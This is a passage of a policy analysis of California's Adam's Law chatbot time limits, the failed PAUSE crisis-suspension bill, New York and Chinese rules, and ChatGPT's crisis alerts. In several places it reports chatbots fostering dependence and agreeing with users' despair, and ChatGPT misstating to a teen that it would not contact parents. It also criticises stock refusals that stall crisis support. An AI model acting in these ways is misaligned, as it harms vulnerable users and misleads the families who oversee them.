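On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. From 1 July 2027, children in the state will by default be limited to chatting with a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. These limits apply even if every reply is harmless, whereas the court cases required proof that a company's words or silence did harm.

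The limits will reach well beyond apps such as Replika. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose assistants, whatever their makers intended. Time spent doing algebra with one of these assistants would count towards the limit in the same way as time spent confiding in it.

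### From a reminder to a time limit

California's first chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, was much gentler. An operator that knew a user was a minor had to remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot wasn't human. The child could ignore the reminder and keep chatting. Operators didn't have to send these reminders to users whose age they didn't know, which gave them a reason not to find out users' ages.

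The legislature also passed a far stricter bill that year, AB 1064, which would have stopped operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a total ban. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. He promised to work on another bill. SB 1119 is stricter than the reminder but less strict than the ban. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he signed SB 1119 with 12 other bills on children's safety online, including one that bars social media platforms from giving under-16s autoplay and addictive feeds.

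SB 1119 repeals the three-hour reminder on 1 January 2027, but the time limits don't start until six months later. California will apparently require no break reminders for children during the first half of 2027.

### The default settings

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets four defaults for users under 18.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | One hour at most |
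| Total chatting per day | Two hours at most, across all of one operator's companion chatbots |
| Push notifications | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off, with exceptions |

The operator must let parents, and only parents, adjust each of these settings. It must also let parents of children under 16 switch off access completely. Adam was 16, so the law named after him would not have guaranteed his parents that option, though they could have shortened the time he was allowed to chat.

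If no parent has linked an account to the child's, the defaults stay in place. This also seems to apply to emancipated minors, whom a court has released from their parents' control. Their parents don't count as parents under the law, so a 17-year-old who lives alone and pays her own rent may have nobody who can lift the limit.

An operator that doesn't determine a user's age has to treat that user as a child. It can't change the defaults until it actually knows that the user is an adult. The assistant could therefore stop after an hour for a 45-year-old who refuses an age check.

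The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. An operator could presumably still use a disclosure of an earlier suicide attempt to recognise danger later, but couldn't remember the child's favourite band. Users aged 16 and 17 can also return to stored conversations if the operator doesn't build a lasting profile from them. This weakens one argument for the one-hour limit. If safeguards fail after hundreds of messages, a break helps only if the next session starts afresh, but a 16-year-old can apparently continue the same long conversation.

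The law doesn't define a continuous session or specify how long a break must last, so two minutes might be enough. It also doesn't specify when a day begins. If the count restarts at midnight, a child could chat for two hours before midnight and two hours after it, with short breaks.

The law limits how long a child can chat with an assistant, but neither the June draft nor the final version restricts the time of day. The draft would have banned push notifications only during certain hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), while the final version turns them off all day. Adam's last conversation took place at about 4:30 a.m., and a child who wakes at that hour will still be able to open an assistant.

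### If time runs out during a crisis

Suppose a 15-year-old spends 55 minutes on a history essay and then writes that she doesn't want to be alive. The operator must have a crisis protocol that offers timely support within the service and refers her to a crisis line. If the operator determines the threat is credible and imminent, it must also alert a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach 988 or a similar line. But the time limits have no exception for a child in crisis, so the default setting would end her session five minutes later.

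The operator can probably obey both rules up to a point. A closing screen with a button that calls 988 isn't chatting in the ordinary sense, so it could stay up after the hour ends. The operator could also warn her before then and use the remaining minutes to help her think of someone to wake. This may not be enough for a girl who can't face speaking to a person, and nobody in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline.

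It is less clear whether the assistant may keep replying. The operator could argue that its duty to provide support overrides a default setting, but the law doesn't rank the two. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a company for answering a suicidal child for an extra twenty minutes, and the child couldn't sue unless those minutes caused harm. A cautious operator might end the conversation anyway, because a timer is easier to build and defend than a judgement about who is in crisis. The statute could have removed this doubt with one sentence allowing a conversation to continue while the crisis protocol is active.

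### Bans on urging a child to stay

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Similar rules cover excessive flattery, advice on hiding use from parents, and claims to understand the child through a special relationship. That last rule could apply to the reply in the Raines' complaint in which ChatGPT said that it, unlike Adam's brother, had "seen it all".

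These rules apply from the first minute, so they can prevent harm that occurs before a time limit takes effect. They also address one cause of long sessions. If a boy writes that he should go to bed and the assistant begs him to stay, forbidding the begging is a better remedy than a time limit, however long he has been chatting.

Borderline cases will be harder. If a lonely child asks whether he can talk again tomorrow, a plain yes seems acceptable, but "I'll be waiting for you" seems to invite him to rely on the assistant. Business groups complained that the June draft didn't distinguish replies that harmfully discourage breaks from ordinary good-faith ones. An assistant that suggests finishing the last question of a practice test before stopping is, strictly speaking, discouraging a break.

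The law does not require operators to ban all sympathy, because comforting a child is different from encouraging reliance. It also explicitly allows a chatbot to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

### Enforcement

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a careless fault in a timer let 10,000 children exceed the limit, the penalty could reach $50 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the operator to change its conduct.

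A child can sue for damages if an operator causes actual harm by breaking the crisis, time-limit or conduct rules, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. SB 243 guaranteed anyone injured by a violation at least $1,000 per violation, but Adam's Law sets no minimum. Since few families could prove that a third hour of chatting caused an injury, prosecutors will probably have to enforce the time limits.

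Operators must also arrange independent audits, the first by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Obeying the law doesn't release an operator from other legal duties, so a family could still bring a negligence claim over a conversation that stayed within the one-hour limit.

### New York and China

New York has had a time-based rule since 2025, but it only requires a notice. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The rule covers adults as well as children. State legislator Alex Bores told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that the interruption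 can disrupt a growing emotional attachment.

A second New York law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October 2026, restricts how chatbots behave with minors but sets no time limit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits flattery, claims of a personal relationship and unprompted questions about a child's feelings. It also bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that the child shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Unlike California's memory rule, it has no safety exception. If a girl mentions a suicide attempt on Monday, the assistant apparently can't take it into account on Tuesday, though the pharmacy cases would suggest that it should.

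*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who warns that vague terms make it hard to tell ordinary conversation from prohibited behaviour. A time limit avoids this problem because anyone can check whether an hour has passed.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, and exempt work assistants, question-and-answer tools and educational services. Minors may use the covered services only in a special mode with time limits and parental controls, and can't have virtual partners or relatives. Providers must also let any user leave promptly, without trying to prolong the conversation.

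China's rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but lawyers and commentators disagree about who gets it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties that arise when a user shows signs of dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as a duty to all users, regardless of age.

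| Law | Who is covered | Time rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Break reminder every three hours | In force until 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Children and users of unknown age | One hour per session, two hours a day | Limits start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York, first law | All users | Notice every three hours | In force |
| New York, second law | Minors and users of unknown age | None | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
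| China | Users of emotional AI services | Two-hour reminder, plus time limits for minors | In force |

### Evidence from games and gambling

Nobody has yet measured how a legal time limit affects children's use of chatbots. The closest evidence is discouraging. It comes from video games, which governments in East Asia have restricted for years.

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared play before and after the rule, using records of more than 7 billion hours from about 2.4 billion accounts. Heavy play meant at least four hours a day, six days a week. After the rule, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play that heavily in a given week. The researchers had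 been looking for a fall, and had decided in advance that an increase this small would not be meaningful. The result held in a further analysis that accounted for a stricter 2021 rule, which allows minors one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

The records didn't include players' ages, so they are limited evidence about children. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts, stopping all of them would have cut the total by only a tenth, and a rise in adult play could easily have hidden that drop. Alternatively, children may have played on adults' accounts.

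From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of school students from 2011 to 2015 to compare teenagers covered by the ban with older ones. They concluded that the ban made no practical difference to internet use. It mostly didn't apply to mobile games, and a child could get round it with a parent's identity number. The government dropped the ban at the start of 2022.

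Research on gambling suggests that a forced break can even make people keener to continue. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 141 university students to play computer blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Those given the eight-minute break reported a stronger craving to continue than those given none. This was a small laboratory study of a simulated game, and it measured craving, not how much people went on to gamble. But if conversation works similarly, a child stopped by the timer in the middle of an absorbing story may spend the break waiting to return.

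California's limits could work better than the gaming rules because the operator will often receive an age signal from the child's own phone. They could also work worse, since a child who has used up two hours with one operator can switch to another without breaking any rule. Researchers could study the limits' effects by comparing users just under 18 with those just over it, who are similar in most ways but face different limits. Sleep and distress would be more useful measures than hours on one app, which could fall because children had moved elsewhere.

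### The case for a stopping point

The one-hour limit ends a conversation with software somewhat as a tired friend would, but without anyone rejecting the child. A girl who has spent an hour going over the same argument with her mother in a chat may be glad of an excuse to go to bed.

The limit also requires no diagnosis, so it works even when the assistant has missed every sign of distress. It costs the operator almost nothing to run, and because every operator has to apply it, none loses young users to a rival by being the first to end their chats.

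TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the law replaces each operator's assessment of risk with one fixed number. It said any rule would have to suit a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork as well as a child using a companion app. The objection to a single number is reasonable, but operators who earn more from longer sessions are poorly placed to set the limit themselves. Letting parents adjust the limit partly answers the objection for families with a linked account. China's exemption for study and work tools answers more of it, although a child can start using an assistant for homework and come to confide in it, as Adam did.

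There is little evidence for choosing one hour rather than half an hour or three. Even the heaviest user in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged well under an hour a day, so Adam's Law would hardly have affected the participants if they had been children. The law is aimed at people like Adam, who allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day, and nobody has run a trial on such people. The limit would have cut his time almost in half, to two hours a day, which is still long enough for most of the exchanges in the complaint.

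### What the limits could cost

A child who loses an assistant halfway through a conversation may move to a worse one. Just Security reports that when new rules took effect in China, the country's two largest AI apps gave about ten days' notice before shutting down the personas their users had built. The apps, Doubao and Qwen, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Some people mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Smaller apps kept running, and Just Security warns that users may migrate to them. In California, smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032, so a child who leaves a large operator may move to one that does not yet have to be audited.

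Operators can also avoid most of the law by excluding children. They would then have to check ages and publish how they do it, but wouldn't need time limits or a crisis protocol designed for children. Character.AI had already announced a ban on under-18s after families sued it. Exclusion may be good for some children, but a boy who talks to nobody else would lose access entirely because of a law meant to limit his use. Newsom said he wanted to avoid a similar outcome when he vetoed AB 1064.

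Age checks burden everyone. Eichen and Leong explain that California will rely first on a signal from the user's device or app store, which reveals fairly little because it gives only an age bracket. Website users may have to do more, because the state's draft regulations reject a simple statement of age and permit methods such as facial analysis and government identification. Someone who wants to ask about an abusive husband, or about his own drinking, may not want to show a passport first. New York's new law deals with this better. Until the state's rules on age checks are in place, operators must offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must generally delete the information straight after the check.

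The law's most troubling effect is on children whose parents are a danger to them. A 14-year-old whose stepfather hits her and controls her linked account might have been asking an assistant whether what happens at home is normal. The law allows the assistant to answer her, but it also requires the operator to let her stepfather cut her hours or switch the service off. An operator must consider the risk of serious harm to a child before alerting a parent to a crisis, but it has no similar duty when a parent changes the settings.

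A child with no linked account is safer in this respect, since no parent can use the app to reduce her two hours. Operators could protect children with linked accounts by keeping a short page about abuse and helplines open even when a parent has disabled chat. Good parents would lose almost nothing, and a violent parent would have little control over whether a child can find help.

### Why adults can keep chatting

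Adam's Law limits how long a child may chat with an assistant, but an adult who proves her age to a Californian operator can chat for as long as she likes. The usual defence of this difference is that children are still learning to judge their own interests and control their impulses, so limiting them is closer to soft paternalism. Parents already decide when children go to bed, and the law gives them a way to limit the use of an assistant too. Overruling a competent adult who enjoys long conversations would be hard paternalism, and would need much stronger evidence of harm than anyone has.

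There is also a legal reason. The Assembly committee's staff argued that AI has no free-speech rights, but they quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein's warning that restricting its output might still violate people's rights. Adults who want to read what an assistant writes have a stronger claim of this kind than children do, and a state that capped adults' reading time would probably be sued.

But age is a rough guide to vulnerability. The law limits a steady 17-year-old to two hours but sets no limit for a 30-year-old man who hasn't slept for three days. Legislators use age partly because it is much easier to check than the man's condition. China is more willing to protect adults from dependence on AI. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that American law leaves relationships with AI to individual choice and steps in only for extremes such as suicide,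 while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationships themselves.

An operator could offer adults the same timer on the voluntary terms of the Australian helpline proposal. A man who knows he chats until dawn when he is low could set a one-hour limit when he is feeling well, with an exception for emergencies and a day's delay before he can remove the limit.

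## The PAUSE bill: suspending the conversation in a crisis

While Adam's Law was moving through the legislature, California also considered a limit that would have applied to adults. AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would have made a companion chatbot stop replying to anyone who repeatedly expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or someone else. Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced it on 13 February 2026, and it died in the state Senate that summer. The pause would have depended on what a person wrote, regardless of how long they had been chatting.

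### From twenty minutes to an open-ended pause

GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces both versions of the bill. Under the February version, the chatbot had to respond to a first statement by acknowledging the user's distress without judgement, encouraging them to seek human support immediately, giving the 988 line's details and warning that a temporary pause might follow. The conversation could then continue. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, or made another, the chatbot had to stop replying for 20 minutes. A message would explain that the pause was meant to interrupt rumination (going over the same painful thoughts repeatedly) and that many people feel relief after a short talk with a crisis counsellor. The chatbot could start replying again after the 20 minutes, and the bill did not require anyone at the company to know what had happened.

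Pellerin amended the bill on 14 April. The operator now had to publish a crisis policy and run a system to detect crises. After a first statement, the user would receive a similar message with a warning that another such statement within 72 hours would suspend the chat until a human moderator had reviewed it. A second statement within that time would stop the replies at once. The moderator, an employee or agent of the operator, had to read the statements in context, decide what to do under the operator's policy and record the reasons. The options included ending the pause, cancelling the user's account and notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities".

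| | February version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| After a first statement | Supportive message, 988 details, notice that a pause may follow | Supportive message, 988 details, warning about the next 72 hours |
| What starts the pause | The user repeats or escalates the statement, or makes another at any later time | The user makes a second statement within 72 hours |
| What ends it | 20 minutes pass | A moderator reviews the chat and decides |
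| Longest possible pause | 20 minutes | No limit |

The 72-hour window was an improvement. Under the February wording, someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts in March and again in June could have had the June conversation suspended. But the amendment set no deadline for the moderator. If a user made a second statement at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and the operator's moderators started work at 9 a.m. on Monday, the pause would last 31 hours without violating the bill.

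Both versions defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to cause harm, judged by its context and not by keywords alone. The word "desire" makes this definition broad. Counsellors at 988 regard a desire to die as fairly common among callers and as a reason to ask more questions, but under the bill a second mention of it would have paused the conversation. If the assistant asked a woman whether she was still thinking of ending her life, answering "yes" could have triggered the pause.

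### Supporters, opponents and three cancelled hearings

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Californian charity that runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it argued that people increasingly turn to chatbots in acute distress, although these tools can't give them appropriate care. Pellerin said a clear break would direct people towards trained professionals when "every minute matters". The California Academy of Family Physicians added that operators could comply using existing technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The state board that licenses therapists also supported the bill but wanted the moderators to be trained, which the text didn't require.

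Most of the opposition came from industry. The California Broadband & Video Association objected that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad, and preferred one from New York that covers only products designed to simulate a relationship. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the bill overly prescriptive. It warned that human review could threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects, and that speech unrelated to a crisis could trigger pauses. Trade groups have an interest in avoiding such rules, but others shared the last concern. Pellerin herself had passed on feedback that the definition might be too broad, and the health committee's staff suggested refining it so that low-risk remarks wouldn't lead to pauses.

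The bill passed the Assembly's committees by 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). It reached the Senate on 21 May. The Senate's privacy committee scheduled three hearings in June and cancelled each at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. Policy committees had until 2 July to report bills, according to the California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026). In *Legislative Update*, a memo to the licensing board dated 23 July, Helms (2026) confirms that the bill died in the privacy committee.

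The session ended on 30 November, so a similar law would need a new bill in the next session, which opens on 7 December. SB 243 still requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but it doesn't require an assistant to stop replying to them.

### Does a pause calm anyone?

The bill began with findings, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) reprints. The first of these findings were that moments of suicidal or violent intent often involve acute distress, narrowed thinking and rumination, "rather than sustained or fixed intent". According to the bill, crisis counselling research also shows that interrupting rumination and introducing "time-based pauses" can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity, but the bill names no study that supports this.

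There is no direct evidence that suspending an assistant's replies calms a person in crisis. Apparently nobody has tested it.

The claim that suicidal intent is often short-lived is plausible, and 988 relies on a similar idea when it sends help to callers who refuse it. But the case for the bill also depended on silence being a good way to interrupt rumination. A woman whose assistant stops replying can go on thinking the same thoughts, with one less thing to distract her. Crisis counsellors interrupt rumination by asking questions, helping the caller think of people to contact and working out a plan for the night. Didi Hirsch's own argument, that "timely human intervention" can reduce the risk of harm within minutes, is a reason to put the woman in touch with a person, but the pause encouraged her to arrange that herself.

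Counsellors in Gould and colleagues' study often judged that the danger had fallen during a call. Those judgements can't prove that talking caused the improvement, but they don't support stopping the conversation. The blackjack experiment gives reason to doubt that breaks always calm people, though it is weak evidence about how breaks affect people in despair.

Researchers could test a pause without experimenting on people in danger. They could recruit adults who were upset about a recent quarrel and randomly assign them to keep chatting, to wait 20 minutes with no replies, or to spend the same 20 minutes on a written coping exercise. They would then measure each group's distress and whether participants had contacted a friend. If the silent wait didn't help people after a quarrel, there would be little reason to expect it to help someone who was suicidal.

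### Mill, Feinberg and an impaired hour

Even a pause that worked would override an adult's wish to keep talking. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use its power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. In Mill's view, though, an official who sees a man starting to cross an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly.

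The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism but accepted soft paternalism, which for him included intervening temporarily to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. In his view, drink, panic, pressure and false beliefs can all make a choice less voluntary. He argued that the more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be before others should leave it alone.

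Imagine a woman who has been drinking after a break-up. At 1 a.m. she writes twice that she wants to die, though by the next morning she would be horrified at the idea. On Feinberg's account, stopping her from acting on that wish would be soft paternalism, because her judgement is temporarily impaired and death is irreversible. It would still be soft paternalism if nobody could yet tell how impaired she was, provided the intervention was brief and someone used it to find out.

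A crisis pause, however, stops her from talking, not from acting on the wish to die. Alcohol can distort her view of whether life is worth living, but she may still be right to want company. Mill's official pulls the man back from the bridge, while the pause would end the conversation and leave her in danger.

Soft paternalism could still justify the pause if the conversation was making her worse and she couldn't see this or couldn't stop. It could also justify a short check on her condition, but neither version of the bill provided one. The February pause lasted only 20 minutes, and nobody would have used that time to find out how she was. The April version added a moderator to read her messages, but he had no deadline and no duty to contact her. He might learn from the chat that she had been drinking, but not whether she had since fallen asleep or was in greater danger.

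The bill would also have applied to a man who has lived with suicidal thoughts for ten years, sees a psychiatrist, and finds it helpful to tell an assistant about them most evenings. He could easily make two such statements within 72 hours, every week. His decision to talk is considered and sober, so if the operator stopped him for his own good, that would be hard paternalism. A moderator might recognise this and restore the chat, but only after the man had lost it for the evening.

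Threats against other people don't raise the same problem, because Mill's basic principle permits interference to protect them. But if a man writes that he is going to hurt his brother, ending the chat does little to protect the brother unless someone also warns him or calls the police.

### Is stopping a form of abandonment?

A stranger who has never spoken to the woman has no particular duty to sit up with her, but someone who has been talking to her for an hour may have assumed one, because she relied on that conversation when she might otherwise have phoned a friend before it got so late. The duty is likely to be stronger for an assistant that has answered her every night for a year.

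Supporters of the bill could reply that the pause sends her to trained counsellors, just as a good friend who is out of his depth finds someone better qualified. But a good friend stays until that person answers the phone, whereas the bill would have cut off the replies before then. She might never call, since no one in the late-night study reported contacting a helpline. If she had already tried 988 that evening and disliked it, the screen would offer her the same number again.

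The April version could also have taught people to hide their distress. Users could infer from its warning that they would lose the conversation if they said the same thing again within three days. The woman could avoid this by writing that she felt better, or by attributing her feelings to a character in a story, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. If the assistant believed her, it would respond less carefully just as she became more alone with her thoughts. The bill's annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention might then have shown fewer second statements each year, and officials could have wrongly concluded that people were safer.

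Users who did speak openly might have felt that the operator saw them as a risk to manage. The bill tried to prevent this by forbidding operators to describe the pause as a punishment. But a user would still have confided in the assistant, lost access to it, and learned that a stranger was about to read her messages and might close her account or notify the authorities. OpenAI's policies, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, already prohibit using its services for suicide or self-harm and list loss of access as a possible penalty. Under such a policy, a moderator could treat a suicidal user as a customer who had broken the rules.

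### Assistants as community helpers

In March 2026, Kaveladze, Ghosh and 12 colleagues proposed nearly the opposite approach in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They criticise companies that protect themselves from lawsuits by having their assistants refuse to discuss a crisis beyond a stock referral to a hotline. In their example, a teenager describes her distress for the first time and gets a standard helpline message. She may feel dismissed and not try again. The researchers are criticising refusals and stock referrals, but a crisis pause combines the two.

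They want assistants to act like community helpers, also called gatekeepers. These are teachers, religious leaders and other people without clinical qualifications who have learned to recognise warning signs, listen, and connect someone with suitable help. They quote a 1971 article that describes the philosophy as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure", because a helper should start from the places where people in the community already look for support.

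An assistant in this role would ask the woman directly how much danger she was in and adjust its response to her answer. It would keep talking to her before and during a referral, and look for a next step she could manage, such as a local peer group, a telehealth appointment, help with housing or a practice run of a call to a crisis line. If she was willing, it would help her write a safety plan. The February version of AB 1988 might have made even the first question unlawful, since it forbade a chatbot to "assess risk levels of a user". The April version only stopped operators from giving users such an assessment during a pause.

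Kaveladze and colleagues think an assistant should say that trained people are more reliable, and should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents. They admit that a humanlike assistant may encourage people to rely on it too much, and that some assistants would be awkward in the role. It would be jarring for a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien to turn into an authoritative helper, but staying in character could be just as inappropriate.

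The paper is an argument and does not test an assistant in this role, so the proposal has no more direct evidence than the pause does. The comparison with human helpers is also limited, because a teacher can walk a pupil to the counsellor's office and notice the next day that she is absent, while an assistant can only suggest where to go.

The paper discloses that seven of its 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing, and that Microsoft Research supported the work. It also discloses that two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. These ties matter most for the paper's suggestion that governments consider a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for developers who can show that their products follow agreed guidelines on crisis support. Microsoft could benefit directly from that protection. The teenager's case doesn't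 depend on who employs the researchers, but legislators should get independent advice before they decide what a company must prove to qualify.

### When the conversation is the danger

People who call a suspension abandonment are assuming that the assistant was helping. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London who describe an "echo chamber of one". A chatbot agrees with a vulnerable user's distorted belief, the user writes something more extreme, and the chatbot agrees with that too. If the woman's assistant is telling her that nobody else will ever understand her, she may be safer without its next reply, even if that leaves her alone.

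The best defence of the bill is that a model that has begun to encourage despair can't be relied on to detect its own mistake. Following community-helper principles would require the most from the model when it was least reliable. A pause needs only a separate system that can recognise two fairly explicit statements. The April version would also have required a person to look at the chat. The Raines allege that Adam's conversations continued despite OpenAI's automated flags.

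How far this defence justifies the pause depends on how often the paused conversations are harmful. Let *q* be the share of paused conversations that were making the user worse, *g* the average harm that stopping one of them prevents, and *l* the average harm that stopping one of the others causes. The pause does more good than harm if *q* × *g* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *l*. If *g* and *l* are equal, more than half of the paused conversations would have to be harmful. If *g* is four times *l*, because encouraging despair is much worse than leaving someone without a reply, more than one in five would have to be harmful.

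Nobody has measured *q*, but it probably varies a great deal between assistants, as the quality of replies did in Peart and colleagues' tests. A uniform rule would therefore harm users of the best assistants most. A legislature could instead require pauses only from operators whose assistants fail an independent test of long conversations about suicide. This would also give companies a reason to improve their assistants.

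An operator could also stop the open-ended conversation without going silent. After a second statement, the assistant could switch to a small set of tested replies, asking the woman whether she is safe, helping her think of someone to wake, and staying with her while she contacts 988. A moderator would have to join within minutes. This would break a harmful loop and still put a person in charge, without punishing her for being honest. It would require the operator to have trained people on duty at 2 a.m., which the April version did not require.

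## ChatGPT's crisis alerts: handing a user over to another person

During a crisis, an assistant can try to bring in another person instead of going silent, as the PAUSE bill would have required. ChatGPT refers users to crisis lines, and OpenAI can also alert a teenager's parent or someone an adult user has chosen in advance. But software may detect danger at 3 a.m., when everyone who could visit the user is asleep.

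### From a warning sign to an alert

Automated systems check ChatGPT conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. If they find any, ChatGPT may encourage the user to contact a crisis line and show the details of a local one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update meant to catch subtle cues that emerge over time. Most models missed such cues in Peart and colleagues' tests.

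The operator can also change which model replies. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This moves the user to a different model but does not alert another person to the danger.

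*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional alert for adult users, launched in May 2026. The user names one adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT notifies the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to reach out to the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the chat, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in.

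According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers see the conversation only after the user has received the warning, so she has a chance to call her friend before OpenAI does anything. She can also remove the contact at any time, so the arrangement doesn't bind her if she changes her mind in a crisis.

Parents can receive similar alerts if they link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI sends an alert. OpenAI also tells parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents again get a brief description of the concern but no transcript. The parent or the teenager can end the alerts by unlinking the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them.

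OpenAI is much more cautious about contacting the emergency services. Its *Helping people when they need it most* said in August 2025 that the company did not report self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. A month later, *Introducing parental controls* said OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. By April 2026 OpenAI was notifying the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. For users at risk of harming themselves, its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises only that ChatGPT will direct the most serious cases to emergency help. A 988 counsellor who judged the same person to be at imminent risk might have to send an ambulance without that person's consent.

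### Claude and the other assistants

Saltz and Leibowicz compared six companies' policies as of February 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude to adults and showed a crisis banner when a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) detected signs of suicide or self-harm. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. DeepSeek had published no policy on the subject. As far as they knew, no company put suicidal users directly in touch with a person or reported them to the police.

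A banner leaves the next step to the user. An unnecessary banner does little harm, but if a user ignores one she needed, nobody who knows her will find out. Trusted Contact, which came later, reaches some of these users but intrudes more on their privacy.

The nonprofit Partnership on AI, which published Saltz and Leibowicz's primer, has sorted the industry's responses into six types. Its summary, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, lists problems the companies share: no method of assessing risk predicts suicide well, and some users prefer talking to AI and don't want to be handed off to a person.

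### What Adam's Law requires in a crisis

When an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law requires it to alert a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach 988 or an equivalent crisis line, or do both. Under the text GovBuddy reproduces, the operator must send the alert as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child.

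An operator can comply with this duty without telling a parent, even one who has linked an account, by giving the child a button that calls 988. If no parent is linked, or an alert would endanger the child, the crisis line is the only option.

An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child, and children with linked accounts must know in advance that this could happen. ChatGPT may not yet make this clear. In tests by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, it told the user of a linked teen account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were switched on.

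A stricter rule applies after the harm. If the operator knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that she has died or seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. This rule has no explicit exception for a dangerous parent. An operator that had protected a girl by offering her 988 instead of alerting her violent father might therefore have to contact him after she hurt herself. It could argue that telling him wasn't "practicable", but the legislature could have removed the doubt by repeating the earlier exception.

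### Testing the parent alerts

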